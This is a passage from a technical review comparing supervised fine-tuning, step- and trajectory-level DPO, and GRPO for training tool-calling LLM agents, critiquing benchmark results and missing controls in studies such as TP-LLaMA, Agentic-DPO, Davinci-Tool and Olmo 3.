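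DPO mainly made the agents more consistent, raising the share of problems they solved on all four attempts by 1.1 to 2.5 points. This gain and the smaller rise in accuracy per attempt largely reflect the same improvement. If every problem were equally hard, raising accuracy from 96% to 97% would raise the chance of succeeding on all four attempts by 3.6 points. Consistency still matters to a developer whose agent gets only one attempt at each task.

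As in FinTrace, SFT made the largest model slightly worse, and DPO more than reversed the loss. DeepSeek may have been a poor teacher for a model this strong. On AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission puzzles, DeepSeek solved 48.4% of the training problems on all three attempts, while the untuned 27-billion-parameter model solved 78.5% of the test problems on all four. SFT used only DeepSeek's good trajectories, but the approach they demonstrated may still have been less reliable than the model's own.

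DPO had a larger effect on how the agents reached their answers. Averaged across benchmarks, the share of attempts with both a right answer and a meaningful formal translation rose by 3.6 to 5.0 percentage points over SFT. The preference pairs rewarded this combination, but the check for a meaningful translation is loose, because a translation can pass the relevance part by mentioning a quarter of the question's main words.

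### The same amount of computing spent on SFT

Ganguly and colleagues also ran the control that FinTrace lacks, giving the 4-billion-parameter SFT model more SFT with the same amount of computation as DPO. They then tested the models on 1,000 problems from five of the harder benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy per attempt | Right at least once | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
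| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |

More SFT made the model as consistent as DPO did. The DPO model still led by 1.2 points in accuracy per attempt and 1.8 points in problems solved at least once, but chance could explain much of these small leads. These scores are far below the main results, in which the DPO model averaged 89.5% on the three spatial reasoning benchmarks in this group, so the test conditions must have differed.

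The tie may understate what DPO can do, because the rejected trajectories came from another model and few were hard negatives. Even so, DPO's clearest effect on the answers was a gain in consistency, and that gain did not require any rejected trajectories.

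## Comparing single decisions within a sequence

When an agent makes three correct lookups and then cancels the wrong order, a preference pair can cover only the cancellation. The prompt contains everything before that step, the chosen output cancels the right order, and the rejected output cancels the wrong one. DPO doesn't penalise the lookups, because they are part of the prompt.

Agents trained on such pairs have usually beaten agents trained on complete trajectories. However, it is hard to decide which of two actions is better when the result arrives many steps later. It is also unclear how much of the gain over SFT comes from the rejected actions, because the main experiments leave out the SFT runs needed to measure this.

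### What the label has to measure

For a single action *a* in situation *s*, the penalised objective behind DPO has the solution

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected penalised reward after taking action *a* in situation *s* and continuing optimally. *V*(*s*) depends only on the situation, so it cancels when both actions in a pair start from the same one. The luck term that complicates complete trajectories is also absent, because the pair ends before the tool replies. The label is therefore right if the chosen action has the higher *Q*. Researchers can't observe *Q* directly, so they estimate it from a successful search, an expert's choice or the results of trying each action.

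If the two actions come from different situations, *V* doesn't cancel. *SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on safety in agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, compared pairs of actions from the same situation with pairs of separate attempts. In one version of the separate-attempt pairs, both attempts had to complete the task, so that they differed only in safety. The paper attributes its better results to comparing actions from the same situation. For web agents, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends grouping recorded steps by page and goal, then pairing an action that passed an automatic check with one that failed it.

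### TP-LLaMA and failed branches

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, made step-level pairs from data that earlier developers had discarded. ToolBench includes solutions that ChatGPT found by depth-first search. ChatGPT made one tool call after another until it reached an answer or gave up. When it gave up, it returned to an earlier step and tried something else. Each search produced a tree with a successful path and often several failed ones, but earlier developers had used only the successful paths for SFT.

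The researchers turned the dead ends into rejected outputs:

1. They discard trees that have no failed branches.
2. They follow the successful path and stop wherever ChatGPT tried more than one call.
3. The call on the successful path becomes the chosen output, and each alternative becomes a rejected output in its own pair.
4. They train a model with SFT on successful paths and then with DPO on the pairs.

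In one pair, a user wants the details, reviews and offers for a product. The agent has already fetched the details and reviews. The chosen call fetches the offers, while the rejected one fetches the details again.

The main assumption is that a failed branch began with a mistake. That is clearly true of the repeated call, but in other cases the first call may have been fine and ChatGPT may have gone wrong later. The order of the search could also bias the pairs. ChatGPT was shown the calls it had already tried at a step and asked for a different one, and the search stopped once it had an answer. The chosen call is therefore the last one tried at that step, and some pairs may just teach a model to prefer ChatGPT's later calls to its first.

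Chen and colleagues built 69,393 preference pairs and used 8,202 of them to train TP-LLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B. Its average pass rate on ToolBench was 65%, compared with 53% after SFT alone, and it needed 22.6 steps per task instead of 32.1. Three other base models gained 8 to 18 points.

However, an attempt passed if it ended with an answer that didn't contain words such as "sorry", even if the answer was wrong. The gain shrank when GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers resolved the requests. With one version of GPT-3.5 as the judge, the pass rate was 36% after DPO and 29% after SFT. With another, it was 53% and 50%. TP-LLaMA tends to attempt a partial answer instead of giving up, and the original pass rate readily counts such answers as passes.

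The result also depended on the amount of data. On tasks that combine tools from different categories, the pass rate rose from 35% after SFT to 61% after DPO. With about four times as many SFT examples and five times as many pairs, the pass rate was only 36%, which the researchers attribute to possible overfitting. They argue that pairs of complete paths would generalise less well, but report no scores for such pairs or for further SFT on the chosen calls.

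### Where two attempts diverge

Tang's experiment on τ²-bench gives an idea of how often the first action that differs in a failed attempt is the real mistake. The method takes a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, finds a point where they diverge and pairs the two actions. It then checks the pair against the benchmark's list of correct actions, and drops it if the successful attempt had already made an error or if the failed attempt's action was correct.

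This check removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. Most developers don't have a list of correct actions for their own tasks, so they would have trained on the pairs that the check removed.

DPO on the remaining 161 pairs raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355. This is weak evidence of a general improvement because the model was tested on its training tasks and the result is the best of 16 training configurations. In that configuration, the chosen actions' average log-probability rose by 0.03 and the margin reached 2.83. In another, the log-probability fell by 1.16 while the margin reached 5.05, an effect called likelihood displacement, and the model lost much of its earlier ability on airline and retail tasks. A developer choosing between the two by margin alone would have picked the worse model.

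The pairs didn't help with telecom tasks, where about half of the attempts used up all 50 steps before the agent changed anything. No single lookup was the mistake, so there was no obvious action to reject. Pairs of complete trajectories may suit this failure better, since in FinTrace they sharply reduced the share of attempts that the larger model left unfinished.

### Agentic-DPO and the model's likeliest mistake

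Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO needs neither a search tree nor a failed attempt. It starts from expert trajectories and asks what the model would have done at each step:

1. Train the model with SFT on the expert trajectories, and freeze a copy as the reference model.
2. At an expert step, sample four possible next actions from the current model.
3. Discard any that don't parse or that match the expert's action, such as a call to the same tool with the same arguments. If none are left, skip the step.
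4. Make the expert's action the chosen output and the most probable remaining action the rejected one.
5. Train on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT loss on the expert's action, then sample new mistakes from the updated model and repeat.

Agentic-DPO never executes the model's actions, which saves compute, but it therefore has to assume that any action different from the expert's is worse. For example, if an agent could identify a customer equally well by email address or by name and postcode, and the expert used the email address, Agentic-DPO would train the model against using the name and postcode. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) similarly criticises preference methods for agents because they don't treat different successful actions in the same situation as valid alternatives.

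Chen and Yuille also acknowledge that the method covers only situations found in the expert trajectories. The model learns to avoid a wrong step but is not trained to handle the situation that follows if it takes one.

They address part of this problem by changing the training examples. Some versions insert an earlier mistake and its error message into the history, so the expert's next action becomes a recovery. Others rename a tool in both the tool list and the answer, for example from `find_user_id_by_name_zip` to `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`, or write the same call in another format. The right decision stays the same in every version, which should stop the model from learning to prefer a particular wording.

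### Scores against SFT and ETO

Chen and Yuille tested three Qwen3.5 models and averaged three runs of each. In Mind2Web, a model chooses the next click, selection or text entry on a web page. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Model | SFT | SFT on reformatted examples | ETO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench | 2B | 57.1 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| StableToolBench | 4B | 65.2 | 82.0 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
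| StableToolBench | 9B | 78.5 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
| τ-bench retail | 2B | 18.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 35.2 |
| τ-bench retail | 4B | 20.4 | 26.5 | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| τ-bench retail | 9B | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 41.4 |
| Mind2Web | 2B | 35.4 | 42.1 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| Mind2Web | 4B | 38.6 | 46.1 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| Mind2Web | 9B | 45.6 | 52.4 | 56.8 | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO scored highest in every row of the table. Its lead over ETO, which pairs complete trajectories, was usually between 1.6 and 7.6 points. The exception was the 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, where ETO's three runs had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Agentic-DPO's was 3.5, so comparing single decisions also seems to have made training more stable. It is unclear whether ETO used the reformatted examples. If it didn't, the table understates how well comparing complete trajectories can work.

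The τ-bench results are the most useful because the agent has to complete a whole conversation. The StableToolBench scores appear to come from matching single actions against the expert's, which suits a method that trains the model to prefer exactly those actions. The τ-bench scores still need some caution, because the paper doesn't say whether the released retail trajectories used for training overlap with the released retail tasks used for testing.

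### Reformatting, rejected actions and extra SFT

The source of the gains differs by benchmark. For the smallest model on StableToolBench, reformatting the SFT examples added 26.3 points and the preference stage added another 7.5, so most of the improvement came from better supervised data. For the largest model on τ-bench, reformatting added only 2.1 points and the preference stage added 17.6.

On StableToolBench, though, the gain attributed to the preference stage and to reformatting depends on which is added first. Without any reformatting, Agentic-DPO still scored 88.0%, which is 30.9 points above plain SFT, and reformatting then added only 2.9 points. The two seem to fix many of the same errors, and either one alone provides most of the combined gain.

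Reformatting matters more when the tools look unfamiliar. Chen and Yuille altered StableToolBench by renaming tools and fields, adding irrelevant tools, shortening descriptions and making similar changes. On this version, the smallest model scored 85.5% with the full method and 76.6% without reformatting. It is hard to tell how much the preference stage adds here, because the paper gives two scores for SFT on reformatted examples, 81.1% in one place and about 61% in another.

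The other ablations removed the supervised parts. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary version of StableToolBench.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| SFT on reformatted examples | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |
| Without reformatted examples | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Without the SFT loss during DPO | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Without SFT beforehand | 0.0 | 0.0 |

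Without SFT beforehand, neither model produced any action the program could parse. When the preference stage trained them on the pairs alone, without the SFT loss, both models scored about 10 points lower than they had after SFT on reformatted examples.

The very low β of 0.008 may be one reason. Agentic-DPO divides it by the square root of the longer action's length, which gives about 0.0015 for a 30-token call. Even at a margin of 100, the pair's weight would fall only from 0.50 to 0.46. The DPO loss therefore keeps pushing down the rejected action's probability almost indefinitely, and the SFT loss is needed to keep the expert's action probable.

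The same low β makes it hard to attribute the gains to the rejected actions. At the start of training, the DPO loss has a much smaller gradient than the SFT loss, pointing in roughly the same direction, so the preference stage resembles further SFT. This stage also concentrates on steps where the model still makes mistakes, because the method skips any step where all four samples match the expert or fail to parse.

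A fair control would continue SFT on the same selected expert steps for the same number of updates, but the paper doesn't report one. The closest comparison is dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which changes how the SFT loss weights tokens and uses no rejected actions. On τ-bench, the largest model scored 21.7% with SFT, 33.0% with DFT and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO, so DFT accounts for more than half of the gap between SFT and Agentic-DPO. The remaining 8.4 points may well come from the rejected actions, but they could also come from the choice of steps.

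Two smaller experiments suggest that Agentic-DPO doesn't need much data. With a quarter of the expert trajectories, it matched SFT trained on all the reformatted examples. Sampling more than four actions per step brought little improvement, so one plausible mistake per step seems to be enough.

### Transfer to BFCL

Chen and Yuille also trained the 9-billion-parameter model on ToolACE and tested it on version 3 of BFCL, which uses different tools. "Live" questions come from real users, and the rest were written for the benchmark.

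| Training | Non-live | Live |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 56.11 |
| SFT | 81.87 | 51.54 |
| Agentic-DPO | 84.17 | 57.18 |

SFT made the model worse on both groups, by 4.6 points on live questions, while Agentic-DPO finished slightly above the untrained model. But this test didn't include SFT on reformatted examples, and seeing the same call under several names and formats could by itself have kept the model from depending too much on ToolACE's style. In DiaTool-DPO, further SFT also damaged ordinary calls, while DPO did not.

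### Davinci-Tool and restored environments

An expert's choice is only indirect evidence that an action is good. *Davinci-Tool* instead tries different actions from the same point and checks how the task turns out. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, including the contents of its database. The researchers had already generated such environments for SFT, along with programs that check whether each task is complete, and they reused both for DPO:

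1. The SFT model attempts a task, always taking its most probable action. The software saves the state of the environment before up to ten of its decisions.
2. At each saved point, the model proposes two alternative actions by random sampling.
3. The software restores the saved state and runs each alternative. The model then continues to the end, again taking its most probable action at every step.
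4. The task's program checks the final result.
5. If one action led to success and another to failure, they become a preference pair. Each saved point provides at most one pair.

A task needs at most 21 complete runs, one for the original attempt and two for each saved point. DPO trains only on the two differing actions, not on anything after them.

Pairing actions by their outcomes avoids penalising a valid alternative just because an expert did something else. If identifying the customer by email and by postcode both lead to success, the two actions don't form a pair. This also reduces, but doesn't remove, the risk of blaming an early step for a later mistake. Each action gets only one continuation, so the method has to assume that the different action caused the different result.

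Suppose the better of two actions leads to success 70% of the time and the worse one 50%, independently. The better action succeeds while the worse one fails in 35% of cases, and the reverse happens in 15%. Of the pairs in which only one action succeeds, 30% would therefore have the wrong label. Always taking the most probable action makes each continuation repeatable, but a small difference in wording can still change the rest of the conversation. Running several continuations for each action would give more reliable labels but use more compute.

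*MATRIX* (Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that work with images and documents, using labels that are easier to produce. At each step, the software runs several candidate actions, and a language model picks the best one from their immediate results. The agent continues from that action, and every other candidate becomes a rejected output, even if it would have worked just as well. The procedure produced 11,000 pairs but doesn't check whether the preferred action led to a better final result.

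Reinforcement learning can also use branches from a shared state. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that GRPO, which rewards outputs that score above their group's average, has a gradient of the same form as step-level DPO when the group consists of branches from one search tree. The two methods differ only in how they weight the comparisons.

### What 1,150 pairs added

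The researchers first trained Qwen3-Coder-30B with SFT on 30,395 verified trajectories, then with DPO on 1,150 pairs. They tested it on τ²-bench, MCP-Atlas and the multi-turn part of BFCL V4. MCP-Atlas covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
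| τ²-bench, average | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench retail | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| BFCL multi-turn, average | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary conversations | 43.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| Long context | 36.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| Missing function | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Missing parameter | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

SFT accounted for about nine-tenths of the total improvement on each benchmark. DPO added 3.1 points on τ²-bench, 2.2 on BFCL and 3.4 on MCP-Atlas. These are useful gains from a small set of pairs, especially as the test tasks came from different environments.

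The percentage gains are also small in absolute terms, corresponding to seven more retail tasks out of 114, 17 more BFCL conversations out of 800 and three more MCP-Atlas tasks out of 89. The researchers trained with a single random seed and report no repeated runs or error bars. Even SFT, which clearly improved the model, turned 78 successes into failures across the three benchmarks while turning 441 failures into successes. The three extra MCP-Atlas tasks could easily be due to chance.

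Nearly all of the BFCL gain came from conversations with a missing parameter, where the score rose by 8 points, or 16 conversations. Liu and Han found that BFCL's scorer skips the turn where the model should ask for the missing value, so the score can't show whether DPO taught the model to ask. The gain might come from better calls once the user has supplied the value, or even from the model asking fewer questions. The score on missing functions fell by 1.5 points, which is only three conversations.

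The paper also lacks a control trained with SFT on the preferred actions. This would have taken little compute, since those actions average 68 tokens and total about 79,000. Unlike the original SFT data, they are the model's own actions at points where its choice seemed to affect the result. Training on them without any rejected actions could be enough to make the model choose them more often.

### Verified suggestions from a stronger model

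The alternatives in *Davinci-Tool* all come from the model being trained, so DPO can only reinforce actions that the model already sometimes takes. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added suggestions from a stronger model. The researchers collected failed attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose five alternatives at each step and score the actions. They kept steps where the agent's own action scored poorly and an alternative scored well.

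The agent then carried out the alternative and tried to finish the task by itself. If it succeeded, the alternative became the chosen output and the original action became the rejected one. This check matters because the smaller model would gain little from a suggestion that only Claude could follow up. The pairs covered 16% of the steps in the trajectories.

The trained agent answered 49.5% of 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a test of research with tools, compared with about 36% after SFT. Li and colleagues averaged three runs. They also compared the method with several others built on the same agent, including ETO, and it beat all of them by at least 5 points on both GAIA and a second benchmark of 100 search tasks. One of the other methods was step-level DPO that used Claude's scores without checking the final result, so that check probably helped, although 5 points is only about five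 questions.

They also tried SFT on the agent's own successful attempts, but the resulting model scored 34.9% on GAIA, which was no improvement. This is better evidence against plain imitation than the other step-level experiments. But those attempts didn't contain Claude's suggestions, which gave the DPO model new actions to learn from. SFT on the verified suggestions alone would have shown whether the agent also needed to train on its own mistakes.

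## Whether more supervised data or reinforcement learning does as well

A DPO model usually has advantages over the SFT model it started from besides the DPO loss. It has trained for longer, often on new prompts, and a verifier or a stronger model has selected the preferred outputs in its training data. More SFT on those outputs might bring the same gain, and so might reinforcement learning with the same verifier.

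In some experiments SFT did about as well as DPO, but in others it made the model much worse. Reinforcement learning matched Agentic-DPO on τ-bench with the largest model, but each training step took over eight times as long. None of these experiments compared all three methods using the same data and amount of computation.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Suppose a developer trains a model with SFT on 10,000 tool calls, then with DPO on 2,000 new requests, and accuracy rises by three points. The gain could come from the 2,000 extra correct calls, the extra training steps, the verifier's selection or the rejected calls. Three controls help to separate these:

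- SFT on the chosen outputs alone gives the model the same new correct calls without the rejected ones.
- Rejection sampling has the model write several outputs for each prompt, keeps the ones that pass the verifier and runs SFT on those. (In the version that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes, a reward model picks the best output.) This tests whether the model can learn enough from its own successes.
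- Equal compute means running the extra SFT until it has used as much computation as DPO. An equal number of steps isn't enough, because a DPO step processes two outputs.

Each method also needs its own settings. In a function-calling comparison, *Every Sample Counts* (2026) tried three values of β and three training lengths for DPO and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy.

The tool-use studies that tested extra SFT as a control got different results. Extra SFT harmed ordinary tool calls in the experiment by Jung and colleagues, matched DPO for consistency in *Sequent-Prover*, and performed worse than ETO.

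The clearest evidence that rejected outputs can help comes from outside tool use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The developers suspect that the chosen responses were worse than the model's earlier SFT data, so imitating them could not improve it further.

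None of those ten benchmarks covers tool calls. The closest is IFEval, which checks whether a response follows exact instructions. The IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 76.0 with more SFT and to 75.2 with DPO.

### What filtered examples add

A small amount of extra supervised data can improve a model a lot. In *CacheRL* (2026), a paper on multi-turn tool-calling agents, the original SFT set had 3,689 trajectories. GPT-5 graded 1,527 more and gave 673 of them at least 3 out of 5 for answer quality. Adding those 673 to the SFT set raised the model's validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607. If the developers had used them as the chosen outputs for DPO, without also running SFT on them for comparison, they could easily have credited the gain to the rejected outputs.

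The 673 trajectories that passed the filter averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original set, and training on them alone cut the share of tasks on which the model called a tool from 83% to 52%. Combining the two sets avoided this drop.

Rejection sampling can also add to the gain from DPO. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this on chemistry problems. Qwen3-8B scored 31.0% after its first stage of training. DPO alone raised this to 37.1%, and rejection sampling followed by DPO raised it to 42.8%. Both approaches used nearly the same number of preference pairs, so about half of the total gain depended on the rejection-sampling stage. Qwen3.8-27B started at 79.0% and gained almost nothing from DPO, with or without rejection sampling.

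SFT on a model's own trajectories may not be enough to teach it when to call a tool. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on trajectories that used tools for tasks the model had failed without them. Accuracy improved, but the number of tool calls fell meaningfully only for Qwen3-1.7B, by 18%. It rose slightly for Qwen3-4B and also rose for Llama-3.1-8B. Luo and colleagues, however, found that Llama-3-8B became more selective after SFT on its own correct answers.

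### How GRPO trains a tool call

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the usual reinforcement learning method for tool calls. It uses the verifier throughout training, where DPO typically uses it beforehand to label pairs:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for one prompt, often four or eight.
2. The verifier gives each output a reward *r_i*.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the output's advantage:

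$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. A limit on the size of each change keeps training stable.
5. The updated model writes new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model writes four calls for the Oslo request, and three are correct while one specifies Fahrenheit. With a reward of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one, each correct call has an advantage of 0.58 and the Fahrenheit call has one of −1.73. If all four calls are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a model that is right 90% of the time, this happens 66% of the time with four samples and 43% of the time with eight.

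On a model's own outputs, GRPO, DPO and rejection sampling all start by pushing in the same average direction for any one prompt. Let *p* be the chance of a correct output, and let *g₊* and *g₋* be the average gradients of log π over correct and incorrect outputs. The average over all outputs is zero, so *p g₊* + (1 − *p*) *g₋* = 0, and therefore

$$g_+ = (1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

SFT on a correct sample follows *g₊*. DPO on random pairs of correct and incorrect samples follows *g₊* − *g₋*, multiplied by β/2. GRPO, with a large group and rewards of 0 and 1, follows the same difference multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The methods differ at first only in how much each prompt counts:

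| Chance of a correct output | Rejection sampling | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | β/2 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | β/2 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | β/2 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | β/2 | 0.10 |

(This assumes one correct sample or one pair per prompt. In practice, a prompt contributes nothing to DPO or GRPO unless the samples include both a success and a failure.)

Rejection sampling gives the most weight to hard prompts that the model answers correctly at least once, while GRPO gives the most weight to prompts it answers correctly about half the time. The methods diverge further after the first step, because GRPO keeps sampling new outputs while ordinary DPO reuses the same preference pairs.

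### Rewards for tool calls

Developers disagree about whether to reward a nearly correct call. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit. A response gets up to 1 point for its format and between −3 and 3 for the call, depending on how many tool names, argument names and argument values match the reference. The correct weather call gets 4 points in total and the Fahrenheit call gets 2.5.

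Under the same formula, a call to the wrong tool with the right arguments also gets 2.5 points. *MATCH* (2026) criticises such rewards and gives credit for arguments only if the tool name is right.

In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 if both the format and the call were correct and 0 otherwise. It scored 84.8% on BFCL. Partial credit for format lowered the score to 83.7%, and adding credit for the tool name lowered it to 82.6%. They suspect that partial credit let the model earn reward for superficial features. Qian and colleagues instead found that more detailed rewards made learning more stable and effective. All-or-nothing rewards produce more groups in which every output scores the same, so the better choice may depend on how often the model already succeeds.

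### The Dialpad study

Laskar and colleagues at the communications company Dialpad ran the broadest comparison of SFT and GRPO for tool calls. They trained all six Qwen3 models on each of three collections in three ways: SFT alone (using LoRA), GRPO alone, and SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. The table shows exact-match accuracy on test questions from the same collection as the training data, averaged over the six models.

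| Collection | Untrained | SFT with LoRA | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 44.3 |

SFT came first in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, GRPO in two and the two-stage method in one. Laskar and colleagues used the same scoring program for the reward and the test, so a mismatch between the two can't easily explain why GRPO usually did worse than SFT. GRPO also used much more computation per example.

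When the training and test data differed, GRPO scored highest in 29 of 54 settings, SFT in 19 and the two-stage method in six. GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than a point. But in 18 of those settings the model was trained on a mixture of all three collections, so it had seen examples from the test collection. In the other 36, GRPO led SFT by an average of 1.4 points and a median of 2.2.

Some individual scores were also far below the averages. The two smallest models scored about 45% on xLAM after SFT on Glaive, but above 70% after GRPO on the same data. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% on xLAM after GRPO on ToolACE, compared with 75.5% after SFT. The many ToolACE examples with no tool call might have taught the model to skip calls, but Glaive contains even more of them, and GRPO worked well on that dataset.

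The study shows how much a comparison depends on the SFT baseline, though it didn't test DPO. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO beat full fine-tuning on all three collections by 2.0 to 2.9 points, but LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 3.5 to 7.6 points. If Laskar and colleagues had used full fine-tuning as their only baseline at this size, they would have concluded that reinforcement learning was better.

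The training data mattered even more. On xLAM's test questions, SFT models averaged 87.8% after training on xLAM, 82.5% after training on the mixture and 64.8% after training on Glaive. DPO's average gains in *RaTA-Tool* and *Davinci-Tool* were all under 4 points. A developer could gain or lose that much by changing the SFT recipe, so small DPO gains are weak evidence for DPO unless the SFT baseline was carefully tuned.

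### Two studies in which GRPO beat SFT

Qian and colleagues trained four models on 4,000 examples from ToolACE, xLAM and Hammer. The table shows their overall percentage accuracy on BFCL version 3. The last column shows accuracy after training the SFT model further with GRPO on the same 4,000 examples.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 42.6 |
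| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 45.5 |

GRPO beat SFT by 5.5 to 21.9 points on the Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. The largest gap is partly due to SFT making the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before training. GRPO didn't recover the lost performance when it started from the SFT model.

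The two methods also learned from different material. The SFT examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which the models had to imitate, whereas GRPO scored only the format and the calls and let each model find its own reasoning. GRPO went through the data 15 times with four samples per prompt, so it trained on up to 60 outputs for every example. (The paper's scores may also contain an error. After SFT on just 400 examples, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models have identical results in six of seven BFCL columns.)

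With a stronger baseline, Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They used 5,518 ToolACE examples and averaged accuracy on two groups of single-turn BFCL questions. SFT on the calls alone scored 81.5%, SFT with written reasoning scored 82.7%, and GRPO scored 83.2%. SFT on half the examples followed by GRPO on the rest also scored 83.2%. GRPO used its data efficiently, scoring 83.0% with half the examples.

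Zhang and colleagues also report that GRPO beat released SFT models trained on the same collections by up to 6.4 points. Those SFT models have 8 billion parameters and their GRPO model has 7 billion, so they can't have started from the same base model.

These findings conflict with the Dialpad study less than they seem to. Both papers tested on BFCL, which differs from their training data, so their results should be compared with Laskar and colleagues' transfer tests, where GRPO also had a small lead. The SFT baselines probably explain the remaining difference in the size of GRPO's lead. Laskar and colleagues note that neither paper systematically compared reinforcement learning with a matched LoRA baseline across many model sizes and collections.

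### Agentic-DPO against GRPO

Chen and Yuille compared Agentic-DPO, their step-level method, with GRPO. On τ-bench retail, their 9-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% with GRPO, far above its SFT score and close to the 41.4% it reached with Agentic-DPO. GRPO's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the two methods were effectively level. Agentic-DPO led GRPO by 3.1 points with each of the two smaller models.

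GRPO outperforms SFT by a wide margin here, but it did worse than SFT in the Dialpad study. Most of the Dialpad tests ask for a known set of calls, which a model can learn well by imitation. In τ-bench, the agent must complete a whole conversation, and reinforcement learning lets it practise in situations that its own earlier actions created.

On StableToolBench, Agentic-DPO beat GRPO by 4.9 to 5.9 points. Chen and Yuille attribute this to GRPO's groups of four actions, which were often all correct or all incorrect. Larger groups would have reduced this problem, so the result is stronger evidence about this GRPO setting than about GRPO in general.

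Agentic-DPO's main advantage over GRPO is shorter training time. With the 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, an Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because the model had to generate new conversations. Total training time also depends on the number of steps and on Agentic-DPO's initial round of SFT. Agentic-DPO also needs expert trajectories, which GRPO can do without if the environment can check the result.

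### Tool-use scores after each stage of Olmo 3

Few developers publish tool-use scores for every stage of a released model. *Olmo 3* reports them for two models that went through SFT, DPO and then a version of GRPO. SimpleQA tests how well a model answers factual questions with web search, and LitQA2 tests how well it answers questions about scientific papers with a tool for searching them. The scores are percentages.

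| Test | Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 7B | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| BFCL | 32B | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| SimpleQA | 32B | 82.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| LitQA2 | 7B | 38.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| LitQA2 | 32B | 47.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 |

DPO added only 0.7 and 1.6 points on BFCL, although it raised the smaller model's score on the MATH benchmark from 65.1 to 79.6. This isn't a fair test of DPO for tool calls, because the preference data contained no tool-use prompts, while the SFT data contained 227,579. The gains on SimpleQA and LitQA2 are therefore a side effect of preference training on other tasks. LitQA2 also has only 75 questions, so a gain of 5.3 points amounts to four questions.

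The Olmo reasoning models provide a better comparison for outputs that a program can check. On IFEval, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.7, 82.3 and 89.0 at the same stages. During reinforcement learning, a program checked whether each response obeyed its instructions. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the larger model's, whether or not it obeyed its instructions. DPO might have done better if the same program had labelled the pairs.

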